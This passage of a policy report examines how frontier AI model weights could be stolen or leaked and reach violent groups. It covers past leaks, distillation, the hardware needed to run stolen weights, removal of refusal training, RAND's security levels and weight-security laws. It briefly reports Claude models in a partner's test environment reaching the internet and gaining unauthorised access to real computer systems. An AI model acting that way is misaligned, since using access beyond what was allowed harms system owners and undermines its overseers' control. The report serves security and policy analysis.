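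David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports his claim. If 3,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent.

Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, because the group's success makes it more likely that others got in too but isn't evidence that a particular government did. Still, the restrictions did not work as intended. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that the hobbyists had the model while the US agency responsible for protecting critical computer systems did not.

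Nobody has reported that the group copied Mythos Preview's weights. The group could query the model only while the vendor's connection worked, whereas anyone who downloaded LLaMA in 2023 can still run it.

### Theft and distillation

No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model. Alper reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. Meta and Mistral had both given their weights to outsiders before their models leaked, and Mistral's model was already out of date.

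Politicians often talk about stolen models. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could sanction China over the "theft" of American AI models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly complained about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies, without access to the strong model's weights.

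In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. In an informal comparison, the resulting model followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did. Researchers at Berkeley later found that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

Companies can now distil models on a far larger scale. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The exact share is hard to determine because the same companies also do original work. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* calls them inventive and credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips, but it too concludes that they could not have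 kept up without American help.

Distillation would be of little direct use to a terrorist group. The group would need a decent model to start from, engineers and a lot of computing power, and would end up with a weaker model than it could probably have downloaded. The indirect effect matters more, because when a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, everyone gets some of the closed model's abilities without any leak.

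However, distillation copies only what the closed model outputs. If Anthropic's filters block almost all biology questions, a competitor can't collect many answers about biology. A distilled model may therefore come close to the original at programming but remain well behind it on the subjects that matter most for weapons. Stolen weights contain everything the original model learned, including the biology that the filters block.

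### What it takes to run stolen weights

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A trillion parameters at one byte each take about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

| Model | Parameters | Bytes for each | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Mistral model, compressed | 70 billion | about 0.7 | about 49 GB |
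| Largest LLaMA model | 65 billion | 2 | 130 GB |
| Hypothetical frontier model, compressed | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB |

The model's size is hypothetical because companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. It is realistic, since Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. A larger model would need proportionally more memory.

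A good home graphics card has 32 GB of memory or less. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. That is enough to hold the hypothetical model, with 128 GB left for the text it is processing. Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts, several times the average use of an American home.

A group could rent the chips instead. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Aum Shinrikyo could easily have paid that, but it is more than most lone attackers could pay, although they might need the model for only a few days. Renting also creates a customer record, which removes some of the secrecy that makes a stolen model attractive.

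A small group could manage with less hardware than these figures describe. Unlike a company that serves millions of people at once, it may need only a few answers a day and can wait for them. It can also compress the weights, as the person who leaked Mistral's model had done, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. The need for hardware therefore makes a stolen model harder to use, but it would not stop a patient group with some money.

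Skilled staff may be harder to find. LLaMA was easy to run because Meta had published the code, and the Mistral model had the same structure as Llama 2, which existing software could already handle. A closed frontier model's structure is secret, and the software that spreads its work over many chips may be specific to the company. A thief would have to copy that software too or work out how to replace it. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human programmers. A group couldn't use a stolen model to help get that same model running, but it could ask a weaker public model.

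The group would also have to undo any training that makes the model refuse requests. This generally takes much less data and computing than training a model from scratch, and users of open-weight models do it regularly.

A government or a competing company could do all of this easily. A well-funded group with a few engineers probably could too, given time. A lone attacker would most likely depend on someone else to do the hard parts. After the LLaMA leak, for example, volunteers wrote free software that let people run the smaller models on ordinary computers. Nobody would do this for thieves who kept the weights private, but if they published the weights, one skilled person could make the model usable for many people who could not have set it up themselves.

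### The head-start argument

Some people think a leak matters less than it seems, because the thief's advantage is temporary. It ends once other people can legally get an open-weight model as capable as the stolen one.

The two weight leaks fit this argument well. Meta released Llama 2, which was better than LLaMA, four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. It released Llama 3, which was better than the leaked Mistral model, less than three months after the Mistral leak. Anyone who planned to misuse either leaked model could have had a stronger one by waiting a few months.

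Estimates of how far open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones range from about four months to about a year. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at about a year in early 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put it at about four months in May. In July AISI found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tasks, and none measures how much the models help with weapons.

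The lag can also differ greatly from the average, depending on the skill. According to CBS News, Moonshot says Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, so there may be no lag on that task. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the closed models at working out where people live from their posts, but much worse at guiding a drone to a moving vehicle. If distillation is one reason open-weight models keep up, they may be further behind in biology, where filters block most of the answers a competitor would want to copy.

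The lag for Mythos Preview may be longer than the average of six and a half months. Mythos was announced in April, so an average lag would have produced an open-weight equal in late October. But 80,000 Hours, writing almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, was still expecting a Chinese model as good as Mythos "within months".

Researchers also usually measure how far open-weight models lag from a closed model's release date, but someone who steals the model during testing has it earlier. If a company tests a model for three months before launch and open-weight models catch up five months after launch, a thief who takes the model at the start of testing has an eight-month lead.

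A lead of a few months also matters more when models improve quickly. If the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind the best one could handle tasks about 55 per cent as long, and a model seven months behind about 36 per cent as long. That difference would matter a great deal for an attack slightly too hard for the weaker model.

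By Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb, a stolen model's lead of four to seven months over open-weight models would give a bomb-maker or a chemist more than enough time, and might be long enough for much of a biologist's work. It would be too short for building a nuclear explosive, which takes years. By the time a group had made real progress on one, open-weight models would have overtaken the model it stole.

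A few months matter most in computer security, because defenders can also use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A thief who steals such a model early gets it while many of the flaws are still unfixed.

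Human bodies can't be patched like software, and vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than most estimates of the lag. So although a leak would bring the danger forward by some months, defenders might not be ready in time even without one.

Defenders also can't use a model that only a thief has, even though they may need to. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Supporters of open weights cite such cases in the dispute over how to regulate them. The cases also mean that a thief's advantage over defenders may be greatest in the months before an equally capable open model appears.

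On balance, the head-start argument is strong for conventional attacks, because public models already help with them, and for nuclear explosives, because a few months hardly matter there. It is weakest for computer attacks, and for biology if open-weight models are further behind in that field than the averages suggest.

### Leaks that stay secret

In all three leaks, someone wanted other people to know. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files in public, and the Discord group gave a journalist a demonstration. A spy or a terrorist would have strong reason to keep a theft secret, so the known leaks are a poor guide to how often people steal models, and especially to who steals them.

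A developer may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer that does notice may not tell the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that spring, but the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024.

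Members of Congress also do not seem to know what AI companies would tell them about a theft. Letters that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published on 30 April asked AI companies for their policy on notifying the government if they suspected that someone linked to China or another foreign power had copied their weights. Companies without such a policy were asked to "state so and explain why". Secret theft is at least plausible, since security assessments reportedly place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the middle of RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

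None of the three leaks is known to have led to a mass-casualty plot. This is only slightly reassuring, because the two models whose weights leaked were too weak to be a good test of the danger. RAND found that chatbots from the summer of 2023 made no clear difference to plans for a biological attack, and LLaMA was no better than those chatbots. A plotter who ran LLaMA at home could also have gone unnoticed. Mythos Preview was far more capable, but the people known to have used it without permission were hobbyists building websites.

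## How well AI companies protect their model weights

A theft of model weights can stay secret, so it helps to examine a company's defences directly and ask which attackers could get past them. The most widely used scale for this is RAND's.

### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and five colleagues set out the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, people from the security industry and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The company staff had a stake in the result because others would use it to judge their employers, but few outsiders know how the companies store and use weights.

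RAND (2024) listed 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used most of them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, and experts rated how feasible each method would be for each class. In one of its examples, an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 per cent chance.

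Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a company would probably need in addition to all those for the lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Access controls, basic encryption, staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every access, outside reviews |
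| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, approval by several people, a programme to detect disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, weights encrypted in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret material |

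RAND is less confident about the highest level, SL5. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers in its row, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those in its row. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The disagreement above SL3 matters less for this report, because SL3 is the level most relevant to terrorist groups.

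RAND's later work has not redefined the levels for weights, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the know-how that developers use to improve their models. This know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. But it is of little use to anyone who can't afford to train a frontier model, and practically no violent group can. The separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts to turn the top level into requirements for data centres.

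### The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

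OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. Neither company disputes the rating in the replies as summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

Anthropic had already admitted something similar in a risk report published on 14 August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary of the 186-page report, lists the attackers that Anthropic's protections are meant to stop: cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no other frontier developer can stop them either.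 The claim about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences and the claim makes its own look better. Its admission about itself is more credible, since it had little to gain from making it.

The admission also fits the reported rating. SL3 is supposed to protect against disgruntled employees as well as criminals, so a company that can stop criminals but not its most skilled insiders would be at or slightly below that level.

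"Slightly below" can still be a serious shortfall, because RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company could have excellent defences against hackers but poor ones against its own staff, and an attacker who recruited an employee would face only the poor ones. SL2 is not designed to deal with insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Gupta writes that the two companies' protections can deter criminals and other non-state attackers. This is probably true of groups that attack from outside, but less certain for groups with help from inside.

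A rating can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI as of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND trial had found no statistically significant benefit from AI. If amateurs can now do what only professionals could do in 2024, the measures RAND listed for SL1 may no longer stop them, and the higher levels could have the same problem. Defenders can also use AI, as OpenAI says it does, so it is unclear which side gains more.

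Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It relies on computing from a growing number of providers, some with better security than others. It also thinks its other safeguards make theft more tempting. When a company checks its customers' identities, keeps records of their use and makes its models harder to imitate, people who want the model without restrictions have fewer alternatives to stealing it.

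Anthropic has not claimed that its present security level is adequate in the long run. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections it promises for dangerous models. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, the third version of the policy, from February 2026, names SL4 in its advice to the industry. If the December reports are right, Anthropic is at least one level below what it recommends.

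### How weights could reach a violent group

Few violent groups could break into a frontier developer on their own. RAND puts the best-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class of attacker as crime syndicates, well below the leading states. It cites claims that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Even Aum Shinrikyo's whole weapons budget was far smaller. A group would more likely get the weights from someone who already had access or was much better at stealing them.

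An employee could steal the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ* mentions Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who allegedly took confidential information about AI chips for a Chinese start-up. The case suggests that a commercial motive can be enough to prompt theft, but it involved neither model weights nor a violent group. No employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have given weights to such a group, and very few would want to.

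However, RAND points out that a recruiter can lie to an employee about who he is and what he wants. An employee who would never knowingly help terrorists might still help someone he believed was campaigning for open science. An employee could also already belong to a violent group. Aum, for example, was good at recruiting young scientists and engineers.

Contractors are the most clearly known source of model leaks, though these have mainly been leaks of access. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview without permission got in partly through a contractor's access. Anthropic's August report describes a much larger gap, in which people working for outside firms to rate its models' answers used the models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the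 most serious disclosure in the report.

About 50,000 people were involved, and only the outside firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught, so nobody at Anthropic saw any warnings. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated questions. This is reassuring, although a search by a model can miss things. If 1 in 10,000 of these people had violent intentions, five such people would have had much of what an access leak offers for almost a year.

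None of these contractors is known to have accessed the weights. Other partners do hold copies, such as cloud companies that run models and customers who run them on their own machines. Mistral's model leaked through such a customer. A developer's security therefore depends partly on how careful other companies are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mistake in an outside firm's test environment that let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. No weights leaked, but the incidents show that a partner's error can undo a precaution the developer was relying on.

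A foreign government is the attacker most likely to succeed in stealing the weights. RAND defines SL4 as the level meant to stop operations that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, and Anthropic says it can't reliably stop the most advanced ones. It is much less clear how the weights would then get from the government to a violent group.

The government might lose the model weights. Even the US National Security Agency, which is secretive and very capable, lost control of a hacking tool that became public in 2017. Within about a month, attackers had used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. But a small, ready-made hacking tool is easier to copy and use than the weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes and need expensive servers. A leak would also have to happen fairly soon to matter,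 because within two years anyone could probably download a better model.

A government that stole a model's weights might also share them with an armed group. Bunn expects fear of retaliation to keep states from giving terrorists nuclear material, but that fear would be weaker for a stolen model, since investigators might never learn which model had helped with an attack. Still, a government that wanted to help an armed group would have little reason to hand over the weights, because it could run the model on its own servers and pass on the answers. That would keep the group dependent on the government and the weights under the government's control.

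The most likely thief is not necessarily the most likely source for terrorists. As an invented example, suppose that over some period there is a 50 per cent chance that a state steals a model's weights, and then a 1 in 50 chance that they reach a violent group while they are still better than what anyone can download. The chance of both is 1 per cent. If the chance of theft by an employee is only 2 per cent, but half of such thieves would post the weights online, the chance of an employee stealing and posting them is also 1 per cent, so theft by an employee could matter as much as theft by a state even though it is much less likely.

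If a thief posts the weights online, a terrorist group can get them without any contact with the thief. Both known leaks of weights became public this way, and neither leaker is known to have had a violent purpose. An idealist who wants everyone to have the model could therefore help a terrorist group more than a spy who keeps it for his government.

### What the main defences are for

In its 2024 press release, RAND named several measures that companies should take first. It judged all of them feasible within a year, although none was yet in wide use. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, several of which match RAND's advice. The public version omits Anthropic's comments on the limits of six of the ten controls. That makes sense, since attackers can read the report too, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

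The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting someone else steal them. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 63 per cent with 1,000 people and about 3 per cent with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access be in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical.

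Part of that disagreement goes away if researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. They need to run experiments on the weights but seldom need the file itself, so a company can keep the file in one place and let them work through a program that carries out certain tasks and returns only the results. Keeping all copies in a few places also makes them easier to monitor.

In the rare cases when someone needs direct access, Anthropic requires a second person to approve it. A dishonest employee then has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and an employee whose account has been hacked gets a warning. Anthropic also requires physical security keys, so a stolen password is not enough, and makes people with powerful cloud accounts confirm their identity every hour.

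Isolating the weights protects against remote attackers. At SL4 a company stores its weights on systems separated from the rest of its network. At SL5 the storage has no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and even approved staff can't carry large amounts of data out of the room.

Encryption has traditionally protected data only while it is stored or being sent. A chip needs the weights in readable form to calculate an answer, and at that moment someone who controls the machine might read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the people who run the server can't look into. This would be especially useful on a cloud company's machines, where the developer has to trust someone else's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in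 mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. Confidential computing is not among the ten controls in ai.rud.is' summary of Anthropic's report.

Supplier checks are needed because AI companies use hardware and software made by others. At SL3, RAND wants the whole supply chain, including air conditioner suppliers, to be about as secure as the developer. At SL5, a developer would use only hardware and software that it made itself or bought from an extremely reliable source.

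### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are very large files, so they take longer to steal than most secrets, such as passwords or chip designs. This gives defenders an advantage, which a company can increase by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. Anthropic's ten controls include such a limit.

Take a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits:

- At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
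- At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The slower limit gives the company three months to notice a theft, though it doesn't make theft impossible. If the company's monitoring had only a 5 per cent chance of spotting the transfer each day, the chance of missing it for 93 days would be about 0.8 per cent. A transfer that took 2.2 hours would almost certainly get through. The company therefore needs both the limit and the monitoring, since slowing a transfer achieves little if nobody is watching for it.

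RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Both views make sense if the experts had different systems in mind. A copy of the weights in storage rarely has to send anything out, so a strict limit causes little disruption, but a copy that serves the public sends out answers constantly. If 100 million people each receive about 1,500 words a day, or roughly 8 kilobytes of text, the total is 800 gigabytes a day. A limit loose enough for this traffic would let out a terabyte, roughly the size of the weights, in about 30 hours. A company running a large public service would therefore have to rely more on identifying what data is leaving than on slowing it down.

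### What stronger security would cost

The most obvious cost of better security is money, and RAND warns that expense and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. By SL4, a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres because it can no longer rely on ordinary hardware for its most important protections. Some of the work for SL5 could take years. The companies have money, and given how much they already spend on training a model, it would be reasonable to spend more on protecting it.

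The companies are probably more concerned about slower research. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that these steps could slow the development of new models. Researchers run fewer experiments when they have to wait for a colleague's approval or can't move a model to another machine. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, both on how much they would help and on how much they would hurt.

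Strong security is hardest to reconcile with the business itself, because a company earns its money by answering millions of people over the internet. In 2024, RAND did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer could protect an unreleased model much better than a public one because few people need to use it, and the unreleased model is the one a thief would most want. But the protection would have to start during training and cover outside testers, and the company would have to loosen it at launch.

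A company that accepted all these costs alone would also risk falling behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and later served as a deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen would also like the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised help, since they can hardly prepare for methods that only intelligence services know about.

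## Policies to prevent leaks and to limit the harm after one

Neuberger wanted someone to require AI companies to protect their models, and this has partly happened. Several laws now cover the security of model weights, but the American ones set no minimum standard and require companies to report a theft only after somebody has been hurt. Separate, mostly older rules cover uranium, synthetic DNA, chemicals and rented computers. These rules would still apply after a leak because they don't depend on which model a group has.

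### Laws on model weights

| Rule | Duty on weight security | Is a theft reportable? | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish security practices and follow them | Only after death or injury, within 15 days | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Only after death or injury, within 72 hours | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same from 2028, with a yearly outside audit | Only after death or injury, within 72 hours | Attorney general | January 2027 |
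| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models | Yes, if the breach is serious, within 5 days | European Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| US export control on weights | A licence to send certain closed weights abroad | No | Commerce Department | Never, because the government withdrew it in May 2025 |

California's SB 53 puts its strictest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. This should cover closed models that the public already uses as well as those still in testing, because a company can sell access to a model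 without releasing its weights.

A company could meet this duty with mediocre security as long as it described that security truthfully. It must explain how it uses national and international standards, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises, since detailed ones are easier to break. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. The law does make it harder to lower standards quietly, since a company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

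The reporting duty has a larger gap, because it usually does not cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". (Exfiltration means copying data out of a system.) The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A shorter limit of 24 hours applies if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both limits apply only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone must be reported only if it meets another part of the definition.

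A warning would be most useful just after a theft, when the group that obtained the model still has to get it running, find materials and prepare. The police could look for signs of this if they knew about the theft. None of the three known leaks would have been reportable under SB 53, even if it had been in force and had covered the models, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The hobbyists who used Mythos Preview are also not known to have accessed its weights.

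An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, was broader. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", as well as unauthorised use of a frontier model, which would include an access leak. In both cases the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be injured first. That wording would have produced more reports of minor incidents, and companies would have had to judge what counted as an increased risk. Still, thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough for officials to read a report on every one.

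The final version of New York's RAISE Act has the same condition of death or bodily injury as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* shows that the duty to describe the security of unreleased weights also matches California's. New York's attorney general will enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

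Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The pre-signing text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must get access to unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted report. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

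An auditor could discover that a company lets far more people copy the weights than its framework allows. But the auditor checks only whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, so a company that consistently follows weak rules could still pass. The bill also protects employees who report violations, and they may be more likely than an audit to reveal a hidden theft.

### Europe and the withdrawn export rule

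The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws on both security and reporting. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A voluntary code of practice explains how, though companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" over a model's whole life to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

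Each company that signs the code partly decides what counts as "adequate" security, because it sets its own "Security Goal", naming the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, and bases its security measures on that goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders among these measures. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, so a regulator at least sees the company's reasoning.

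BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies following the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Copying a model's weights is one example of such a breach, and companies must report it even if no one has been hurt. Officials in Brussels might therefore learn of a theft from a Californian company that California's own officials don't hear about.

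The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that it never offers there. An unreleased model could remain outside them for months.

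In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of certain advanced closed models to US export controls, so companies would need a licence to send them to many countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule, and the official in charge told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the Commerce Department planned a replacement but did not say when it would be issued or what it would contain.

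A licence rule can stop a company from keeping copies of a model's weights on poorly protected servers abroad, which is useful because partners are a known source of leaks. It does not stop thieves, who are already breaking the law by stealing the weights.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both tie security to what a model can do. Anthropic admits that its current protections can't reliably stop the most capable states. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security controls when a model reaches the "High" level. At the top level, "Critical", it also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. These earlier safeguards matter because a thief can copy a model even if the company never releases it.

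Each company decides for itself which level a model has reached, and it can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold. But under California's SB 53, a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no such legal backing. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors could look at how a company guards its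 weights, but the company can ask them to concentrate on how its model behaves instead. Neither account mentions a standard for weight security.

### Questions and bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law, and its members have so far mostly asked questions. In letters, Khanna asked about attempted thefts, and Senator Banks asked whether companies would report a suspected one. Both sought information that the state laws would not require a company to provide until someone was hurt.

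A company can ignore a letter from one member of Congress more easily than a subpoena. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. From January, Khanna's party will therefore control the House committees that can issue subpoenas.

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act is the bill most directly about violent groups. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to produce a yearly assessment of the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it in November 2025. In March 2026 it was still in the Senate's homeland security committee, MeriTalk reported. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

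A yearly assessment could replace scattered company reports and court cases with more regular reporting, though it would not protect any weights. Pfluger has also asked GAO how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to stop this kind of misuse. GAO accepted the request in March but said it was still waiting for available staff.

Senator Hassan will chair the committee that has Pfluger's bill. After GAO covertly tested four chatbots, she announced that one of her first hearings in January would be about AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. MeriTalk reports that she wants Congress to "quickly take up and pass legislation". Her office says she earlier helped introduce a bill against AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber attacks. GAO tested public products with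 their safeguards on, so a hearing about its results could easily leave out model theft.

Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.
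- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and has no binding federal safety standards.

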